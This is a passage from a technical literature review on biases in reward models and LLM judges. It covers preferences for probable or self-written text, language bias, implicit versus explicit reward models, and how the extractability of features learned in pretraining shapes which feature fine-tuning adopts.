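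*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested single words and reports that more frequent English words received higher scores from all ten reward models for a prompt about the "best", from eight for "greatest" and from seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the result for "best" but is a less natural explanation for "worst". The paper suggests that something from pretraining affects the rewards. A word's frequency in English differs from its probability after a particular prompt, so these results bear more on whether evaluators reward common features than on whether they reward probable text.

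Many search engines use fine-tuned models called retrievers to score how relevant a passage is to a query, and retrievers often score AI-written passages higher than human-written ones. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to the lower perplexity of AI text. It uses the passage's source as an instrumental variable, so it considers only differences in perplexity that come from whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. This method is valid only if the source affects the score through perplexity alone. AI writing also differs from human writing in tone and sentence structure, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of these features.

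*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on perplexity measured with the retriever's own network. On a dataset of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever scored the lower-perplexity passage higher only 42.2% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on web search data did so 46.1% of the time. Likelihood cannot explain a preference for AI text in these cases. However, the perplexities may be unreliable, because the researchers calculated them by attaching a word-predicting layer from the original pretrained model to a network that fine-tuning had since changed.

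### Judges that favour their own text

Judges keep the layer that predicts words, so likelihood might affect them more directly. Most of the evidence comes from general chat models that researchers prompted to act as judges without fine-tuning them for it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight LLM judges on pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared. They measured how often each judge chose its own response when people preferred it, and how often it chose the other response when people preferred that one. They defined self-preference as the first rate minus the second. GPT-4's rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, a difference of 0.52, which was the largest of the eight.

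The researchers then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six models whose perplexity they could measure favoured the more probable response more strongly than people did. This tendency was about equally strong whether or not the four models had written one of the responses themselves. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text, since all the models assigned lower perplexity to their own writing than to other models' writing.

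Two of those four models do not fit this conclusion well. Vicuna-7b showed little self-preference and oasst-pythia-12b's was slightly negative, even though both favoured probable text. The researchers left GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, out of the perplexity analysis because they could not obtain its perplexities. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward responses that follow their own policies. That would be a preference for a feature, whether or not the text was probable.

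### Judges that favour their model family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges also favour text from related models. They prompted judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to compare answers from every pair of families in both orders, producing 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers.

The researchers compared how different judges scored the same family's answers, because how much a judge favours its own family over the others mostly reflects which family writes better answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, on a scale where 1 means winning every comparison, while the other judges gave them 0.544. The difference, 7.6 percentage points, is Qwen's same-family advantage. All four families had such an advantage, and the average was 6.7 percentage points.

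Judges also assigned about twice the per-token probability to answers from their own model family. When Awuni and colleagues added likelihood to a statistical model that already controlled for measured quality, length and other factors, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They caution that this does not show that likelihood causes the preference, because something else could make same-family text both easier to predict and more highly rated. Shared features are an obvious candidate. A general measure of style similarity did not predict which answers judges supported, but it was not designed to detect specific habits such as using lists or hedging.

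### Language bias at equal perplexity

If likelihood fully explained a judge's bias, the bias should disappear when two answers are equally probable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. They asked seven judge models to choose between an answer in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Two of the judges, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus-14B, are fine-tuned for judging. The other five, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3, were general models prompted to judge. When the question was in English, most judges tended to choose the English answer.

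The researchers fitted two equations to the judges' preferences:

$$y = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\Delta \text{ppl}, \qquad y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta \text{ppl} + \gamma_{\text{language}}.$$

Here $y$ measures how strongly the judge preferred the first answer, $\Delta \text{ppl}$ is the difference in log perplexity between the answers, and $\gamma_{\text{language}}$ is an adjustment for each pair of languages. If perplexity fully accounted for the preferences, the adjustment would not improve the fit. For the fine-tuned M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding the language adjustment improved the fit, most of all for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba.

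This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a fine-tuned judge can respond to a feature beyond its effect on likelihood. The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's usual style before measuring perplexity, and they acknowledge that errors in this process could make language look more important than it is. When the question was in a language other than the one most common in pretraining text, M-Prometheus-14B almost always leaned towards the answer in the question's language, so it did not simply favour the most common language.

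It is unclear whether reasoning before a verdict reduces these effects. Wataoka and colleagues asked their judges to explain their verdicts first, and most still favoured probable text. Zhou and colleagues asked for only a single digit. Neither study compared the influence of perplexity on the same judge with and without reasoning, and differences between their results could just as easily come from their models or data.

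### Explicit and implicit reward models

Implicit reward models, the kind that DPO trains, calculate their scores from token probabilities, so they are a natural place to look for a preference for probable text. Razin and colleagues, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. The implicit reward is

$$r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

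Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. The two models are identical before training, so every response has an implicit reward of 0, however probable it is. The reward measures how much training has raised a response's probability, not how high that probability was to begin with.

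To see how each type generalises, the researchers worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of a new response. If the hidden states stay fixed, the change for an explicit reward model is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, g \; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $g$ is the size of the loss's slope for that pair. The new response gains reward if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its exact words matter only through the hidden state.

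For an implicit reward model, the change in a new response's reward also depends on whether the response contains the same tokens as the training responses. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

An experiment confirmed the difference. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to score four phrases expressing agreement above four expressing disagreement. Both types were perfectly accurate on those phrases, and the explicit models were also perfectly accurate on paraphrases, but the implicit models were right on only about 2% of the paraphrases.

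The researchers also tested an alternative explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new examples but could not produce a single correct route.

With ordinary preference data, the gap was smaller and did not always favour explicit models. After training on general chat data, explicit models were more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses (66.5% against 60.2%), but implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code (72.0% against 62.1%). DPO is therefore a less convincing explanation for the poor transfer in wassname's project, where the test changed the subject as well as the wording.

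Razin and colleagues also tested judges that are asked whether a response is good, using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These judges behaved like explicit reward models, so taking the reward from a token probability does not by itself make an evaluator depend on a response's exact words.

The formula for explicit reward models also shows how a reward model could learn to favour a feature without favouring probable text. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one for friendliness and one for truth, and the base model represents friendliness with larger numbers. The chosen response is friendly and true, with a hidden state of (3, 1), and the rejected response is neither, at (0, 0). If we leave out $\eta$ and $g$, which are the same for every new response, one training step raises the score of a friendly but false response at (3, 0) by 9, and that of an unfriendly but true response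 at (0, 1) by 1. Friendliness and truth fit the label equally well, but the reward model now favours friendliness because the base model represents it with larger numbers.

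## How pretraining makes some features easier to use than others

According to the salience hypothesis, features that are common in pretraining text become easy to read out of the base model, and fine-tuning builds on the features that are easiest to read out. For example, a base model might represent friendliness more strongly than truth because friendliness is more common in its pretraining text. Researchers have tested parts of this hypothesis separately, mostly on models that are not evaluators.

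### Four kinds of frequency

A feature can be common in pretraining text in at least four senses:

- Word frequency is the number of times a word or name appears. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, an open language model.
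- Fact or concept frequency is how often the text expresses an idea, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Researchers usually estimate it by counting how often "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" occur near each other.
- Author frequency is how much of the text comes from one kind of writer or one register, such as anonymous forum talk.
- Text likelihood is the probability that a model gives to a whole passage. It is not a count. Shuffling a sentence leaves its word frequencies unchanged but makes it very improbable, while a sentence that nobody has written before can be quite probable.

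The persona explanation of the GENIES failures depends on author frequency, but most of the measurements concern words and facts.

### Frequent words and names

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* also tests whether sentiment explains why reward models score frequent English words higher. After controlling for each word's sentiment, the researchers still found a statistically significant preference for frequent words in two of the ten reward models on the prompt about the "best" thing, five on the "greatest" prompt and eight on the "worst" prompt. Sentiment therefore explains most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst".

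Chan and colleagues tested whether word frequency causes a model to adopt a particular rule. They pretrained small language models (163 million parameters) on web text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models picked whichever country they had seen more often. This rule works fairly well because large countries are mentioned more often. The models then picked a country by its position in the question for a while, and finally learned to pick the larger one.

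When the researchers changed the web text so that every country appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the added sentences. This is direct causal evidence, which is rare in this area because it requires pretraining a model more than once. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not for every task and size.

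The models mostly stopped using the frequency rule, but only when the training data included enough of the added sentences. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models learned the correct rule after about 2,500 training steps, but at 0.01% they never learned it. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct answer was also the more frequent name.

### Common facts and linear representations

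A reward model's scoring layer can directly use a feature only if the feature is linearly readable, meaning that some weighted sum of the hidden state recovers it. Fine-tuning usually changes the layers underneath too, so the model can learn to use other features, but it has to change more to do so.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when facts acquire a linear form. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the hidden state at the name, in a middle layer, and $o$ the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers used eight musicians to fit a single approximation for the whole relation:

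$$o \approx W s + b.$$

To test the fit, they used it to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model would predict another musician's instrument. The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score. At eight points in the training of two OLMo models, the researchers compared these scores with how many times each subject and its answer appeared together in the pretraining text.

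The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. Relations reliably scored above 0.9 once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter when in training a relation reached the threshold.

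A model can also recall facts that it does not represent linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues did not retrain the models with different counts, so they do not claim that frequency causes linear representations. It is also unclear how far the thresholds apply to the concepts that evaluators need. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because counting word pairs is a poor way to measure how often such ideas appear. Honesty and instruction-following would be even harder to count, because no pair of words stands for them.

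Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict how often the answers appeared in the pretraining text. Their predictions were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time when they used measures of linear structure, but barely beat a simple baseline when they used only the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. Linear structure therefore carries information about the pretraining text that likelihood mostly lacks.

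A more frequent feature is not always easier to read from a model's hidden states. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) examines phrases such as "pick up" with a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. The probe could identify "up" inside words with over 97% accuracy. In frequent phrases, however, the representation of "up" diverged from its usual form, as if the model stored the phrase as a unit. The phrase's predictability had no such consistent effect. If the same happens with larger units, a model might represent a very common combination of traits as a whole, which would make the individual traits harder to separate.

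### More text from one kind of author

The closest test of author frequency comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive talk. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

They expected the extra posts to make toxicity less entangled with other features. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the hidden state, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

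$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, a scoring layer that subtracts 1 point for each unit along the toxicity direction will also subtract 0.8 points for each unit along the slang direction. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added examples of it.

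Researchers trained probes to detect toxicity from individual attention heads, small components within each layer, in the Olmo models. Average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with 25% forum text than in the one with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. Adding text from one source made a related concept easier to read, but the average effect was small for such a large change in the data. The new topics and slang in the added posts, or the larger total amount of text, may also have contributed. Toxicity is a single trait, so the result does not show that the model formed a persona of a typical forum user.

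### Representing a feature before preferring it

A model can be able to read a feature without preferring to use it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this difference in RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained versions of it on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion.

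They then fine-tuned each model to classify sentences with labels that fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In a simplified example, "These cats are chasing the mouse" has the label 1 and "These cats chased a mouse" has the label 0. A model could learn that label 1 means the main verb ends in "-ing" or that it means the sentence contains "the". The two rules give different labels to "These cats are chasing a mouse", which has an "-ing" verb but no "the". They made 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

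The researchers tested each classifier on sentences where the grammatical rule and the surface rule lead to opposite labels, and scored it by the correlation between its labels and those of the grammatical rule. A classifier that always followed the grammatical rule would score 1, and one that always followed the surface rule would score −1. On a balanced test, a classifier that followed the grammatical rule 75% of the time in both classes would score 0.5.

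In control tasks with unambiguous labels, most of the models could already use both kinds of feature. Models pretrained on less than 100 million words handled two grammatical features poorly, and the researchers excluded such cases. When the labels fitted both a surface rule and a grammatical one, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words generally preferred the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on 30 billion words, preferred grammar with some consistency, and it still often chose the surface rule. The preference therefore shifted somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, long after models had learned to use the features.

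Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small part of the training data with disambiguating examples. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Pretraining text | Disambiguating examples needed for grammar to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1% |
| 10 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
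| About 30 billion words | Already partway there with none |

The last step is less certain than the others because RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and other web text that was not in the smaller models' training data.

Frequency alone does not explain these results. RoBERTa-base usually ignored "the", the most common word in English, in favour of grammar, and the models strongly preferred title case to grammatical features even though it is unusual in running text. More text raises the count of every feature, so something other than raw counts must explain why the preference moved towards grammar. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences generally become easier to separate during pretraining, but at a different pace for each kind of grammatical error.

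### Equal accuracy, unequal room

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied what makes one feature more prominent than another when a network has learned both. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries had an odd sum. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the final hidden layer.

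Variance matters because it is closely related to how fast a scoring layer picks up a feature. If a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of examples and shifts the hidden state by a vector $d$, it contributes a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

In the friendliness example, the shifts had lengths 3 and 1. If each feature is present half the time, their variances are 2.25 and 0.25, a ratio of nine to one. The first training step raised the scores of the two test responses by 9 and 1, the same ratio, because the variance and the score increase are both proportional to the square of the shift's length.

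Both features in the main experiment were equally common, so frequency cannot explain the gap between them. The order of learning explains part of it, since teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made some features present in 50% of examples and others in 10%, and the rare ones accounted for less variance. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because variance scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples containing the feature. This factor falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so a rare feature would account for only about a third as much variance even if it shifted the hidden state just as far.

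The researchers then trained new classifiers on top of these networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features predicted the labels only weakly, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. This is the clearest evidence here that a feature's prominence in a pretrained network affects whether a classifier favors it over an equally predictive feature. It also suggests that the problem is worst when the rival concept fits the labels almost perfectly.

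These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and they learned from labelled features instead of raw text. The pattern also has exceptions. ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, even though they learned colour first. Some combinations of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature.

### Readability beyond frequency

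In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (October 2026) tested how linear readability affects fine-tuning in 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations that the models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model to associate Paris with "crab", without mentioning continents, and tested whether it also chose "crab" for Munich.

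Before fine-tuning, a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's hidden states more accurately for some relations than for others. Across 70 relations, this accuracy correlated with success on new places and names at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. Wrong answers about a place or name also tended to match the probe's top guesses for it.

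Frequency explained little of the correlation between readability and generalisation. The correlations were still 0.85 to 0.91 after the researchers controlled for how often the subjects appeared in a large open corpus, and 0.70 to 0.82 after they also controlled for recall and the numbers of subjects and answers. If frequency directly drove both readability and generalisation, the correlation should have largely disappeared.

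But the result is compatible with frequency acting through readability. Suppose frequency correlates with readability at 0.6, readability correlates with generalisation at 0.9, and frequency has no other effect. Frequency then correlates with generalisation at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The correlation between readability and generalisation after controlling for frequency is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.54}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.54^2)}} \approx 0.86,$$

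which is close to what Mehri and Schütze observed. Their control also used the frequency of the subject alone, which Merullo and colleagues had found to be a weaker predictor of linear structure than how often subject and answer occur together. And the counts came from one corpus, which only approximates what each of the 11 models had read. The finding therefore rules out subject frequency as a full explanation, but leaves open how much the frequency of facts contributes.

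The probe may be connected to the work on variance because it used only the 16 directions in which the hidden states varied most. A feature with little variance could therefore count as unreadable even if the model represented it in other directions.

### Measured and assumed links

The table separates the links that researchers have measured from those that the persona explanation still has to assume.

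| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Frequent names lead a language model to choose them early in training | Shown by changing the pretraining data (Chan and colleagues) |
| Common facts acquire linear representations | Correlation only (Merullo and colleagues) |
| More text from one kind of author makes a related trait easier to read | Shown by changing the pretraining data, with a small effect (Li and colleagues) |
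| Classifiers prefer the feature that takes more room | Observed in small networks (Lampinen and colleagues) |
| Linearly readable facts generalise better after fine-tuning | Correlation across 70 relations (Mehri and Schütze) |
| Common kinds of author become easily readable personas | Assumed |
| Reward models adopt a persona because it is easy to read | Assumed |

Testing the assumed links would require measuring how readable the intended concept and the rival persona are in the same base model, then checking which one the reward model adopts. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for simpler features by measuring extractability.

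## Which of several fitting features fine-tuning adopts

Around 2020, probes of language models such as BERT seemed to contradict tests of their behavior. The probes showed that the models represent a good deal of grammar, including who did what to whom. But tests designed to expose shortcuts showed that the models often ignored this information after fine-tuning. One BERT model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both contain the same words. That rule did not fit even all of its training data, where 90% of the sentence pairs that overlapped in this way were labeled "implies".

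Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how extractable the feature is compared with its rival and how much of the training data contradicts the rival.

### Four kinds of example

Lovering and colleagues distinguish a target feature, $t$, which always determines the label, from a spurious feature, $s$, which often accompanies the correct label in training but may not do so elsewhere. The target feature corresponds to the intended concept, and the spurious feature to a rival.

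Suppose a classifier is meant to give true answers the label 1 and false answers the label 0, and most of the true answers in its training data are also friendly. Truth is then the target and friendliness the rival, and every answer belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Answer | Label | Label if friendliness were the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | True and friendly | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | False and unfriendly | 0 | 0 |
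| s-only | False but friendly | 0 | 1 |
| t-only | True but unfriendly | 1 | 0 |

The "both" and "neither" groups fit either rule. The evidence against the rival is the s-only rate, the share of the training data $D$ that has the rival feature without the target:

$$\text{s-only rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{s-only}}|}{|D|}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 training answers are friendly but false ("s-only"), the s-only rate is 3%. After training, the model's error on new s-only answers shows how much it still relies on friendliness.

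The experiments leave t-only examples out of the training data, on the grounds that real datasets always contain some misleading cues. As a result, a classifier that gives the label 1 only to answers that are both true and friendly fits the three remaining groups perfectly, as does one that uses truth alone, however many s-only examples there are.

### Extractability in bits

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the texts and the pretrained model. They divide the labelled examples into blocks of increasing size. The labels in the first block cost one bit each. A classifier trained on the blocks already sent then predicts the labels in the next block, and each label costs fewer bits the more probability the classifier gave it:

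$$\text{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } i} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Here $n_1$ is the size of the first block, and $p_{i-1}$ is the probability from the classifier trained on blocks 1 to $i-1$.

For example, 1,000 answers could be split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. If the classifier gives every correct friendliness label a probability of 0.99 after 100 examples, each later label takes 0.0145 bits, and the MDL of friendliness is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or 113 bits. Truth could take longer to learn. If the classifier gives correct truth labels a probability of only 0.6 after 100 examples and reaches 0.99 after 500, the MDL of truth is 100 + 400 × 0.737 + 500 × 0.0145, or 402 bits. The classifier ends up equally good at detecting both features, so comparing final accuracy would not show this difference.

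Relative extractability is the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is 113/402, or 0.28, in this example. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the rival.

### How counterexamples offset a head start

A calculation shows why both factors should matter. Suppose the base model represents friendliness with an entry of 3 and truth with an entry of 1, as in the earlier friendliness example. A linear classifier starts with weights of zero. A share $p$ of its training examples are s-only, and the rest are split equally between "both" and "neither".

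In the first training step, each example labelled 1 adds its hidden state to the weights, and each example labelled 0 subtracts it. Friendly true answers add (3, 1), friendly false answers subtract (3, 0), and unfriendly false answers, at (0, 0), change nothing. Leaving out constants, the weights become

$$\left(3\left(\tfrac{1-p}{2} - p\right),\; \tfrac{1-p}{2}\right).$$

Each feature adds its weight times the size of its entry to a new answer's score, which comes to $9(1-3p)/2$ for friendliness and $(1-p)/2$ for truth. Friendliness counts nine times as much as truth when there are no s-only examples, and seven times as much when they make up 10% of the data. Truth counts more only when they exceed about 31%. If the base model had represented both features with an entry of 1, even a single s-only example would have made truth count more.

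Later training steps would narrow the gap, because the classifier would learn most from the friendly false answers it still got wrong. So the rates needed in practice can be much lower than 31%.

### Number sequences and English sentences

Lovering and colleagues first tested their account on a small network with no pretraining. The data were 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. They compared four target rules, each with the same rival feature, the presence of the number 2. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the sequences with s-only examples, which contained a 2 but did not satisfy the target rule.

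| Target rule | MDL(s), thousands of bits | MDL(t), thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains the number 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 176 |
| It has the same number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 398 |

For the easiest target, an s-only rate of 0.1%, or about 200 sequences, was enough to eliminate the network's errors. For the hardest target, the network kept making errors even when s-only examples were a large part of the data. With the harder rules, it also failed on t-only sequences, which it had never seen in training. It may have learned to require both the target and the number 2.

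The largest MDL values are hard to interpret. Sending 200,000 labels with no classifier would take 200,000 bits, yet the labels for two of the rules took more. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes. The values show that these rules are hard to learn from few examples, but the differences between the values mean little.

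The researchers then fine-tuned four pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also tested a small network that used GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. They generated sentences from templates to make 20 datasets, each with its own combination of target and rival. In one dataset, the target is whether "ever" appears where English allows it, and the rival is whether the sentence contains "no" or "not". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the rival and is ungrammatical.

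Each dataset began with 2,000 examples, and the researchers again raised the s-only rate from 0% to 50%. They recorded the lowest rate at which a model's F-score exceeded 0.99, then calculated the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability across the 20 datasets. A negative correlation means that models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract.

| Model | Correlation with MDL(s)/MDL(t) | With MDL(s) alone | With MDL(t) alone |
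|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Network with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio was the best predictor for every model, which supports the account. But on these datasets, the rival's extractability alone was nearly as good a predictor for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the target's extractability hardly mattered.

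When the researchers instead used the area under the loss curve, the correlation with the ratio strengthened to −0.81 for T5 and weakened to −0.64 for BERT, so the ranking of the models depends on the measure. The overall result held for all four pretrained models but disappeared for the GloVe network. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation, so many of its failures were not caused by a choice between features. Lovering and colleagues report a similar pattern for average test performance, which correlated with the ratio at 0.57 to 0.83 for the pretrained models and 0.14 for the GloVe network.

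### Easy targets and hidden ones

When the target feature was easier to extract than the rival, the pretrained models learned it without any s-only examples. Underspecified data can therefore produce the intended evaluator if the intended concept is the easiest one to extract from the base model.

In the opposite case, an easy rival can keep a model from using a target it is able to learn. BERT and T5 detected every target with over 99% accuracy in isolation, but relied on the rival when it was much easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature that is still too hard to extract after pretraining. In the language experiments, however, all four pretrained models eventually learned all 20 targets, although some needed s-only examples to make up a large share of the data. Only the networks without pretraining failed even with many s-only examples.

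Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa models pretrained on more text needed fewer disambiguating examples. On this account, that may be because more pretraining made grammar more extractable relative to surface cues.

### Preferences that precede pretraining

Some features are easier than others to extract from a network before it is trained. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. A linear decoder read colour most accurately from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained the networks on labels that two of these features predicted equally well. The trained networks showed the same order, representing colour more strongly than shape and shape more strongly than texture.

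In some cases, the feature the model did not adopt became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the labels perfectly. Training can therefore weaken a useful feature as well as leave it unused. If fine-tuning does the same to language models, a probe of the base model could detect a concept that the fine-tuned evaluator no longer represents clearly.

In a separate experiment, a small network could predict the label from either a feature that a single layer could compute or one that required combining inputs. It relied more on the easier feature even when that feature matched the label 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time. This preference came from the architecture, the inputs and the training method, so an evaluator's default concept need not come from pretraining text.

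### Ambiguous prompts

Researchers can also test which features a language model favours without changing its weights, by putting ambiguous examples in a prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave prompts to two versions of GPT-3, each with 16 labelled examples that fitted two features equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested each model on 1,200 examples where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers matched each feature.

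Both models relied much more on sentiment than on alternatives such as topic, length and final punctuation. On comments labelled for toxicity, neither model clearly relied on one feature more than another.

In one task, the labels in the prompt matched both whether one sentence implied another and whether the text came from government documents or fiction. The original GPT-3 labeled 88% of the test examples by source. The instruction-tuned version did so for only 29% and labeled the rest by implication. This suggests that an evaluator's default concept could depend on whether its base model was instruction-tuned. But the two versions also had different pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not fully explain the difference.

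Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less natural feature of each pair. Without intervention, the instruction-tuned model followed that feature 30.5% of the time on average. When half of the examples in the prompt contradicted the more natural feature, the figure rose only to 51.6%. Adding a one-sentence explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. Explaining the criterion in words therefore worked better than showing counterexamples, but developers cannot give such explanations when they train an ordinary reward model.

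Si and colleagues show that pretrained models strongly prefer some features over others before any fine-tuning, but they do not show that MDL would predict these preferences. They did not measure extractability, and they say the idea does not extend easily to prompts. They also reach no conclusion on how the preferences arise from pretraining.

### The same account under reinforcement learning

Evaluators often supply the reward for training another model, and that model may also learn the wrong feature. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained the model to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had the target feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating of more than 6 out of 10 at the start of the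 prompt, and the rival feature was the word "review" after the rating.

Relative extractability ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across six such tasks. When training included no s-only prompts, GPT-2 earned more reward on the disambiguating test prompts on tasks where the target was relatively easier to extract. The table shows how much evidence GPT-2 needed on three of the harder tasks.

| Target feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | s-only rate needed for high reward on s-only prompts |
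|---|---|---|
| The prompt calls the work a "film" instead of a "movie" | 0.65 | 1% |
| The rating is more than 6 out of 10 | 0.57 | 5% |
| The opening has an even number of spaces | 0.19 | 50% |

The tasks fall in the order the account predicts. However, the ratios for the first two differ by little more than their measurement error (0.05 each), while one task needs five times as many counterexamples as the other. So the ratio is better at ranking tasks than at predicting how many counterexamples each one needs.

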